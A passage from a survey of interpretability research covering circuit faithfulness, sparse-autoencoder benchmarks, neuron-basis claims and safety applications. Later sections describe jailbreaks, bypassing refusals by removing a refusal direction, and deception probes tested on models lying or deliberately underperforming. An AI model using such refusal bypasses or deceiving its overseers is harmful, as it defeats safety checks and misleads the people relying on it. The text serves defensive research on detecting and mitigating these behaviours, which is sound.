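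Some of the variation comes from the search itself. Gradient methods move the input from corrupted to clean in K small steps. At each step k, they record an activation a_k and the output's sensitivity to it, s_k. The standard method, EAP-IG, and a new one from Wu and colleagues, CEAP, combine these differently:

EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × average of s_k

CEAP: sum of s_k × (a_(k+1) − a_k)

If an activation changes only while the output is insensitive to it, the change has no effect. CEAP then gives it a score of zero, but EAP-IG can still rank it highly. With CEAP, circuits from fresh samples of the same prompts overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more. However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

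Whether these results point to a trade-off depends on which explanation is right. If each circuit works on all the templates, this is non-identifiability again, and a researcher can use any of them. If each works only on its own template, researchers still need to find out whether any circuit within the size limit works on all of them. For word frequency, the edges common to most conditions form a circuit that works in almost all conditions. Wu and colleagues did not look for a similar circuit across templates.

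### Circuit reuse as a warning sign

If circuits can fail on new phrasings, it would help to know in advance when this is likely. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on arithmetic problems such as "44 + 22 =", and on the same problems written out in words in three languages. For each model and format, they identified the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to the choice between adding and subtracting. They based this on the model's own answers, right or wrong, because using the correct answers would have identified the circuit the model should use rather than the one it does use.

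| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Models whose English circuit had more in common with their circuit for digits were better at sums in English. With only 13 models, this might just mean that stronger models do better on both measures. But the pattern also held within models. Twelve of the 13 models were significantly more likely to get a sum in English right when the circuit for digits contributed more to the answer.

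The circuit's contribution predicted wrong answers better than right ones. Answers were almost always wrong when the circuit contributed little, and more often right, though still uncertain, when it contributed a lot. A simpler signal, how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, predicted correctness as well or better. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit accounted for 11.0% of the variation in correctness on English sums and the simpler signal for 11.9%. On Spanish sums, the figures were 5.3% and 20.4%. Each signal added some information the other lacked.

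In the copying experiments, by contrast, overlap barely predicted function within a given model. This is probably because all but the smallest Pythia model could do the copying task in every condition, so there was little failure to predict, whereas models often fail at arithmetic in words. de Varda and colleagues also acknowledge that they identified which units the formats share but not what those units compute. Low reuse is therefore a reason to distrust an explanation in a new format, but the explanation may still fail there when reuse is high.

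### Features that pass the test but play no part

Another danger is that a simplified model can pass an intervention test by using a connection that the network never uses. Unrestricted alignment maps can make any algorithm fit the network, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how linear maps can mislead too.

A toy network makes the trick visible. Its hidden state has two numbers, g and n. The first is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman, and no later part of the network reads it. The second decides the verb, which is plural if n is positive and singular otherwise. Every subject is singular, so n is always −1. Now choose new coordinates:

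u = g and w = n − 2g, so that n = w + 2u

A sentence about a man has u = −1 and w = 1. Replacing u with its value from a sentence about a woman, +1, makes n = 1 + 2 = 3, so the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives n = −3 − 2 = −5, so the verb stays singular. Swapping u makes it look as if the network follows a rule that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, even though g affects nothing.

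The map has joined two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output, into what Sutter and colleagues call a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can always create one if the inputs are separated clearly enough along the first direction relative to how far the state has to move along the second. Even a rotation can create one under stricter conditions.

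They then found a parasite feature for this same gender rule in Pythia-1B. The map was a rotation followed by a free linear map on just two dimensions, and it produced stronger effects than rotations alone.

The gender rule is implausible, and the model's ordinary behaviour contradicts it. Addition is a harder case because the model gives the right answers. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that Llama-3.1-8B stores this carry as a variable. If it does, then replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the zero carry from 18 + 11 should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations found no such variable, but Sutter and colleagues found one using their map.

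They checked it in two ways. First, they moved activations to many points on the map's two-dimensional plane and recorded the output at each. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. The two directions lined up much better for a feature that the model plausibly does use, the agreement in number between a noun and its verb. Second, they deleted the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%.

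The supposed carry variable passes the interchange test but fails an ablation test on the same sums. The failure is good evidence against it, though not conclusive, since networks sometimes compensate for parts that researchers remove. It also doesn't show that the model has no carry variable, because the model could store one in a non-linear form. A researcher who ran only the interchange test would have accepted the supposed variable without seeing the evidence against it.

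### When one network stands in for another

Auditors who cannot see inside a closed model may study an open one instead and hope that the findings apply to both. The open model, then a surrogate, differs from the simplified models discussed so far because it is a full network of its own and no map links its parts to those of the target. But it raises the same question of whether two models that give the same outputs do so for the same reasons.

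In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how much this preference changed. For every pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's.

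The median r² was 0.72 for the answers, but only 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Two models can therefore agree on the answer while relying on different parts of the text.

Part of this gap arises because the models' answers cluster. If two models both get most questions right, their scores form one cluster for true statements and another for false ones, and a line through the two clusters fits well even if the models agree on little else. Deleting a sentence measures a change within one question, so the clusters do not inflate agreement on deletions. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "true", agreement was 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for deletions. For "false", the figures were 0.41 and 0.43. Among questions that both models got right, agreement was higher on deletions than on answers.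 The overall figures therefore show that agreement on answers is a poor test of a surrogate, but they exaggerate how much more the models agree on answers than on reasons.

Similar internals did not guarantee that models would respond alike to deletions either. The open models distributed their attention across sentences in similar ways (median r² = 0.90), but one model's attention barely predicted which deletions would affect another. An auditor who compared only attention patterns would have concluded that the models worked in much the same way.

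Surrogates did better on some questions than on others. Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time on the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer. Chance would give 29%, and a simple count of shared words gave 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen identified that sentence 47% of the time. Selecting the questions on which Qwen was most confident in its answer did not improve the match.

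## Benchmarks that score one feature dictionary on several tasks

Researchers usually find a circuit for one behaviour and score it on that behaviour, but they train a feature dictionary once, on general text, and use it for many purposes. Some benchmarks score the same dictionary on several of these uses, which makes them the most direct test so far of the trade-off between uses. If two uses conflict, the dictionaries that do better on one should do worse on the other.

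### What the training rewards

The training loss of a standard sparse autoencoder adds a penalty for active features to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ĥ = Dz is the reconstruction of an activation h (leaving out a constant). An encoder calculates how active each feature is as z = ReLU(Wh + b). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most features are off on any one token. The average number that are on is called L0, and a larger λ lowers it. TopK dictionaries have no penalty and keep only the K most active features. BatchTopK dictionaries apply the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

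The pressure to use few features has a side effect called absorption, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, illustrate with pigs and mammals. Suppose a network represents "mammal" as a direction m and "pig" as a perpendicular direction p, both of length 1. Its activation is m for mammals in general and m + p for pigs. Two dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly:

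| Directions in the dictionary | Active on pigs | Penalty on pigs |
|---|---|---|
| m and p | Both, at strength 1 | 2λ |
| m and (m + p)/√2 | Only the second, at strength √2 | 1.41λ |

Training favours the second dictionary because its penalty is lower, but its "mammal" feature is off whenever the mammal is a pig. In real dictionaries, a feature for words that start with S may respond to 95% of them and miss the other 5% for no obvious reason. Anyone who used such a feature as an alarm would miss those cases without knowing it.

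Matryoshka dictionaries reduce this problem. Their training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of nested sets of features, from the first few features up to the full dictionary, and each set has to reconstruct the activation on its own. If the smallest set contains "mammal" but not "pig", its squared error on pigs is 2 when "mammal" is off and 1 when it is on, so training keeps "mammal" on. The full dictionary then needs two features for a pig instead of one. If the number of active features is fixed, this leaves fewer for everything else, so we should expect slightly worse reconstruction.

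### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench scores each dictionary on eight metrics:

| Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The network still predicts text well when the reconstruction replaces its activation |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can describe a feature and use the description to pick out texts that activate it |
| Sparse probing | A single feature is enough to detect a given concept, such as the language of a text |
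| Absorption (reversed, so higher is better) | Features for a word's first letter have few gaps |
| RAVEL | Editing features can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Switching off a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switching off the features for one category leaves the detection of other categories intact |
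| Unlearning | Suppressing some features removes dangerous knowledge of biology and little else |

For SCR, the evaluators train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The evaluators then switch off the features most closely tied to gender, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

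score = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 65% to 75% and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 10/30, or about 0.33.

The unlearning metric is the closest of the eight to a safety question. The evaluators find features that are common in a set of biology texts and rare in Wikipedia articles, and set those features to negative values whenever they activate. They then measure the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, counting only settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%.

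### Worse reconstruction, better features

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Most of their comparisons use Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

When L0 was below 100, Matryoshka dictionaries ranked fifth of the seven types on loss recovered. But when L0 was between 40 and 200, they did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. On SCR and absorption, they beat other types by 30–40%. The advantage often disappeared when L0 was above 200. They also had no advantage on SCR in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and similar concepts only weakly.

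Researchers had mostly judged new types of dictionary by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and by that standard Matryoshka dictionaries look slightly worse than earlier types. The standard ReLU dictionaries were the worst at reconstruction but the best at sparse probing when L0 was above 200.

Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions and more accurate descriptions, but they had more absorption, and most types did worse on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that in a larger dictionary a general feature splits into several narrow ones, so switching off a fixed number of features removes less of the concept. But as Matryoshka dictionaries grew, their absorption got only slightly worse and their SCR scores generally improved.

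The number of active features (L0) also mattered. A low L0 often helped with descriptions, while RAVEL scores were highest when L0 was above 400. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for every task, but that 50 to 150 is a reasonable compromise.

### Scores against known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so a dictionary with a good score may still have the wrong features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid this problem by generating artificial activations from known features. They chose 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions and built each activation by adding up 34 of them on average. Some features can appear only when a more general one does, as "pig" implies "mammal". They trained dictionaries with 4,096 features and compared the learned features with the true ones.

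Matryoshka dictionaries again had poor reconstruction but the best features. Their directions matched the true ones most closely, and their features were best at detecting when a true feature was present, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of up to about 0.88. Matching Pursuit, a type of dictionary that repeatedly picks the feature that best explains what is left of the activation, had the best reconstruction but poor features. Packing the true features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, improved Matching Pursuit's reconstruction but made its features worse.

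Part of this conflict is unavoidable when a dictionary has fewer features than the network. Suppose the network has two perpendicular features of length 1, a and b, but the dictionary has room for only one direction. Feature b is present half the time that a is, and never appears without it. On inputs where a is present, a dictionary direction that matches a exactly gives an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting that direction about 32° towards b reduces the error to 0.19, the lowest possible. Because no single direction can both match a and minimise the error, this is a representability problem, and adding a second direction solves it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that minimising error also pushes real dictionaries to mix features.

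However, this conflict is between reconstruction and accurate features, and few safety researchers want reconstruction for its own sake. They use it as a training target because it needs no labels. If a dictionary reconstructs well but detects a concept badly, reconstruction may be a poor proxy for detection. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained probes directly to detect each true feature, and the probes had an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained the necessary information.

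Circuit tracing is an exception, because there the reconstruction error can hide part of the mechanism. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, notes that when researchers trace which features contribute to an output, the error is often among the largest contributors.

### Changing the target or the data

Karvonen tried to improve reconstruction where it matters most. The usual loss treats all errors of the same size alike, even if some of them barely affect the network's output. Karvonen took finished dictionaries and trained them a little longer on a different loss:

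½ [‖h − ĥ‖² + α × KL]

KL measures how much the network's predictions change when ĥ replaces h. The factor α is reset at every step so that both terms carry the same weight. This extra training removed 20–50% of the loss in predictive performance that the dictionaries had caused. Its effects on the SAEBench metrics were mixed:

| Type of dictionary | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR, TPP |
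| TopK (smaller, less consistent changes) | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning |

RAVEL and SCR scores moved in opposite directions for both types, but the two metrics don't have to trade off, because Matryoshka dictionaries did better than the other types on both. The TopK gains are also doubtful, because the same extra training slightly lowered SCR and TPP scores in another experiment.

Karvonen also compared these with dictionaries trained on the combined loss from the start, which preserved the network's predictions about as well but scored notably lower on RAVEL, absorption, TPP and SCR. Two dictionaries can therefore substitute for an activation equally well and still have very different features.

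The better choice of training data can also depend on the task. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on a random sample of activations with others trained on a sample chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied sample gave better automated descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but the random sample gave better reconstruction and better scores on SCR, TPP and RAVEL.

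### An audit of the metrics

All of this assumes that the metrics work. In May 2026, Chanin, a coauthor of SAEBench, published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of six SAEBench metrics. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, and that the others are noisier than people assume.

The first test was to score the same dictionary five times with different random seeds. Since the dictionary stays the same, any variation is noise. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, two single scores have to differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. For one widely used dictionary, this gives:

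| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 features switched off | 0.263 | 0.03 |
| TPP, 20 features switched off | 0.045 | 0.06 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself, so comparing one run of each dictionary provides very little evidence. For SCR, a 30% advantage would be about 0.08 here, which is too large to be noise of this kind.

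A metric can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 dictionaries on the artificial activations from SynthSAEBench and checked whether the metrics ranked them correctly. Sparse probing did fairly well. With ten features switched off, TPP scores had almost no correlation with how closely a dictionary matched the true features. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with ten features switched off but −0.64 with 500, where better dictionaries tended to get worse scores. Even with ten switched off, a perfect dictionary made from the true features got a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

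Chanin then found that, with 500 features switched off, dictionaries' SCR and TPP scores fell over the course of training, as though training made the dictionaries worse. Chanin also trained four similar variants of a Matryoshka dictionary three times each, and only seven of 34 scores differed clearly between the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction or related basic properties.

The case against TPP is strong. SCR is less clearly flawed when only a few features are switched off, because its correlation with the truth was reasonable on the main artificial dataset. The correlation fell to −0.10 on one variation of that dataset, but this figure comes from only five dictionaries. Chanin did not audit absorption or unlearning, and could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability against known features because both need real language.

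The audit also shows that a dictionary can be good at detecting concepts but poor at editing them. Chanin took a working dictionary and shuffled its decoder, so that each feature was still active on the same inputs but added the wrong direction. Scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability did not change, because neither metric uses the decoder. The score on RAVEL, which tests editing, fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

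### Which conflicts survive

Every trade-off that Karvonen reports in the fine-tuning study involves a gain or loss on SCR or TPP, so the trade-offs disappear if those two metrics are unreliable. On the remaining metrics, ReLU dictionaries improved on two tasks and TopK dictionaries got worse on two. Of the five main conflicts in these studies, this is the only one that faulty measurement could explain completely.

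| Reported conflict | How it looks after the audit |
|---|---|
| Good reconstruction or accurate features | Holds up, and appears with known features too |
| Large dictionaries have better descriptions but more absorption | Plausible, but Matryoshka dictionaries largely avoid it |
| Descriptions benefit from few active features, RAVEL from many | Plausible, but a middle value may be good enough for both |
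| Fine-tuning helps some tasks and harms others | Nothing left without SCR and TPP |
| Varied training data improve descriptions but harm RAVEL | Plausible, but based on only two ways of choosing the data |

Matryoshka still has an advantage, but a weaker one. Its win on TPP could be noise, and its win on SCR depends on a doubtful metric. Its results on RAVEL and absorption do not have these problems, and the artificial data independently support the same conclusion.

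The correlations between metrics are also evidence against a general trade-off. If doing well on one task usually meant doing badly on another, the metrics' rankings of dictionaries would be negatively correlated. When Chanin compared four very different dictionaries, the average correlation between rankings was +0.44, so a dictionary that did well on one metric tended to do well on others. For four similar dictionaries it was +0.08, about what noise would produce. Four dictionaries are a small sample, and an average can hide a conflict between two particular tasks.

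None of the surviving conflicts is a proven representability problem, which would require showing that no dictionary of a given size and L0 does well on both of two tasks that people care about. The researchers trained all these dictionaries mainly to reconstruct activations, and none of them for two of the tasks at once. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a method trained specifically for RAVEL. It scored 0.87, well above the 0.71 of the dictionary in Chanin's noise test, so the usual training leaves a good deal of room for improvement. I think a poor training target explains most of these results better than a true trade-off does. The conflict over L0 is the most likely exception, but whether it matters depends on how much error each task can tolerate.

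### Does a network have natural units?

Some of these problems might disappear if dictionaries contained the units that the network itself uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders do not find such units, although researchers once hoped they would. A canonical set would be unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some added new information, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. A feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so it was divisible. They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

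Very different sets of features can also pass the same test, which is another example of non-identifiability. Chanin cites earlier work which found that dictionaries differing only in their random training seed share only about 30% of their features. Ghosh and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens could reconstruct almost as well as one trained on 500 million, although only 2% of its features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

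The network's own neurons are at least the same for everyone who studies it. Most researchers had given up on them because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. A famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both have in common, according to a Newsroom America report on the essay (2026). Cammarata also reports that with an improved design and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the network's last layer are easy to interpret.

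For language models, the claim is that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Newsroom America also reports that some researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

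In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

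This may help explain an apparent contradiction with SAEBench, where automated descriptions were much less accurate for neurons than for dictionary features. SAEBench tests whether a description predicts when a unit is active. Describing what the "John" neuron responds to takes a list of unrelated topics, even though one word is enough to describe what it does.

### What the neuron results were tested on

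The case for neurons rests on several different queries:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons a model needs for ordinary prediction, and whether short descriptions predict when neurons become active.
- Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented related concepts.
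- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used neurons to trace circuits and found that they gave as sparse a description as SAE features.
- In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried neurons on safety tasks, including detecting harmful text, steering and auditing.

These results cover more kinds of query than most studies of dictionaries, but researchers can choose different neurons for each task, so the results do not show that one small set of neurons serves every task. Tigges and colleagues tested ordinary prediction on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen subnetworks, about 8%, raised average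 prediction loss by 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models also have far more neurons, so the largest needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

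A readable explanation has to leave out most of a network's neurons. Even if neurons are the right units, researchers still have to decide which ones to keep for each question.

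## Safety tasks and audits of large models

Some researchers have tested dictionaries and probes on questions a safety team would ask, including whether a user means harm, whether a model will refuse and whether it is lying.

### Do dictionary features make better detectors?

There is a good argument that probes should work better when they use only a few dictionary features. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation, so it can learn accidental differences between its training examples. A probe limited to a few features has fewer chances to do that. If those features match concepts that the network uses, the probe should also work better on unfamiliar inputs.

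Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, most of which have little to do with safety. One task is to tell whether a headline ran on the front page, and another is whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text and picked the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes. They trained a classifier on those features and compared it with five standard methods that use the raw activations.

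They then imitated a practitioner who tries every method on a validation set and keeps the one that scores best. The SAE probe scored best on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it among the methods slightly lowered the average score on new data. SAE probes also did not help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

For eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test inputs, for example by translating them. SAE probes often performed worse on the changed inputs than ordinary probes did. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature does not respond to the French phrase at all. Its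 label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate only for English, the language in which it had been checked.

Kantamneni and colleagues cite a contrary result, in which modified SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-relevant datasets. However, those SAE probes could use the whole text, while the ordinary ones could use only a single token. In Kantamneni and colleagues' own experiments, SAE probes that used the whole text beat ordinary probes limited to the last token 19.6% of the time, but only 8.7% of the time once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too.

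### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on a safety task. The task is to train a classifier that uses the activations of Gemma 2 9B on a user's prompt to predict whether the user wants something harmful. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but asked only for something like a word count. A second test set used different sources, new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

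Ordinary probes had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single dictionary feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument for dictionaries were right.

Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This probe could use every feature, so it lacked only the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

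| Dictionary | AUC lost on familiar prompts | AUC lost on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Trained further on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original dictionary, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. An evaluator who tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the dictionary kept all the relevant information. Smith and colleagues take the result as a sign that the dictionary discards information about harmful intent. The information may instead survive in the reconstruction, with the probe having learned to rely on something else. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help distinguish between these explanations.

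The team decided to give research on SAEs a lower priority, though it found one good use for them, which was exposing a flaw in its data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless examples suspiciously well, and the team discovered that only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this flaw presumably helped the ordinary probes as well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also found that ordinary probes outperformed SAE features at detecting whether a question is answerable, at least within a single domain.

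Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not produce probes that generalise better. In Marks's view, the DeepMind experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about dictionaries.

A commenter in the same discussion added that the network's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one behind the labels. A dictionary could then describe the network correctly and still predict the labels less accurately than a probe trained on them. The commenter suggested predicting the network's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. A company that screens prompts wants to know whether people would call them harmful, and the ordinary probe is clearly better for that. An auditor may care more about what the network treats as harmful,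 which this experiment did not measure.

### Refusal depends on the training text

Researchers often study refusals using a "refusal direction", the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found this single direction highly effective for steering a model towards or away from refusing. A dictionary meant for safety work should be able to express this direction with a few features.

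Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B. They trained two dictionaries with 32,768 features each on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. On chat data, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance and the web dictionary 75%, a small difference on the usual measure of reconstruction.

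The web and chat dictionaries differed greatly on the refusal direction. It took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary. The closest web feature responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", while the best chat features responded at the end of a harmful request, just before the refusal. Removing one chat feature's direction from the activations bypassed the model's refusals slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself.

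Kissane and colleagues had hoped to train one dictionary and reuse it for any task, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely to work. They did not rule it out, since a much larger dictionary trained on varied text might work for both kinds of data, as might an efficient way of adapting an existing one. The DeepMind team later tried adapting a dictionary for a model about 18 times as large. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap between the dictionary and ordinary probes in detecting harmful intent, and training a new dictionary on chats from scratch did no better. The wrong training text therefore explains only part of the failure there.

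A model may have more than one refusal direction. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), different kinds of refusal and non-compliance have different directions, but steering along any of them similarly makes the model refuse more often, even when the prompt is harmless. Any of these directions can therefore be used to increase refusals, but explaining why a model refused may require telling them apart.

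### Steering against jailbreaks

Steering can also defend a model against jailbreaks, but it usually has drawbacks. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that amplifying refusal features made a model harder to jailbreak but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even on safe inputs.

A newer method does better. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, choose features in a different way:

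1. Give the model a harmful request on its own, then the same request inside a jailbreak. Compare the dictionary features on the words that both prompts share.
2. Keep the features that change consistently across many such pairs.
3. While the model writes its answer, push those features back towards their values on the plain request.

They compared this with ordinary steering, which uses the average difference between whole activations. The table gives safety scores out of 100 against twelve kinds of jailbreak, at the strongest setting that lowered scores for general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency by no more than 10 points each.

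| Model | No defence | Ordinary steering | Steering with a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 |

The dictionary's advantage is negligible on one model and large on another. It was often larger against a thirteenth attack, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers. This attack lowered Llama's safety score to 17. When steering could lower each measure by at most 25 points, dictionary steering raised the score to 67, while ordinary steering raised it to only 18.

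Dictionaries are not always the best defence, though. Retraining the model to resist disturbances in its activations, using about twice as much training data, gave Qwen a safety score of 79.5 and left it more useful than dictionary steering did at the setting in the table.

Assogba and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 13 dictionaries that differed in sparsity. Neither the number of active features nor the reconstruction error consistently predicted the balance between safety and usefulness, so a researcher who chose a dictionary by either measure could easily have missed the best one for this job. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, from the team behind the 113-task study, likewise warns that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

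The algebra of the method suggests why reconstruction matters so little here. Let h be an activation, z its features and D the dictionary. The method adds a shift s to the chosen features, converts the result back into an activation, and then adds back the reconstruction error, h − Dz:

new activation = D(z + s) + (h − Dz) = h + Ds

The original reconstruction cancels out, so the dictionary contributes only the direction Ds, and the error, meaning whatever the dictionary fails to capture, passes through unchanged. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, the probe on reconstructions had no access to the error. The same gap in a dictionary can therefore ruin a detector while barely affecting steering.

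Successful steering did not bring much understanding. Among the 25 top-ranked features in Llama, the first responds to text about legal limits on speech, and others respond to text about musicians or healthy drinks. However, all 25 were less active inside a jailbreak, and 19 never activated there. Jailbreaks may therefore work partly by suppressing features that the plain request would activate.

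### One probe for every kind of lie

Researchers often train deception probes on pairs of instructions. They give the model the same factual statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. They hope it learns to recognise the intention to deceive, whatever the topic.

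In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) wrote many versions of these instructions, including sixteen that each targeted a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, white lies or concealment. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers from Gemma 2 9B. In some datasets the model lied under pressure, and in others it deliberately did badly on a test.

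| Probe | Average AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic instruction to deceive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best targeted probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

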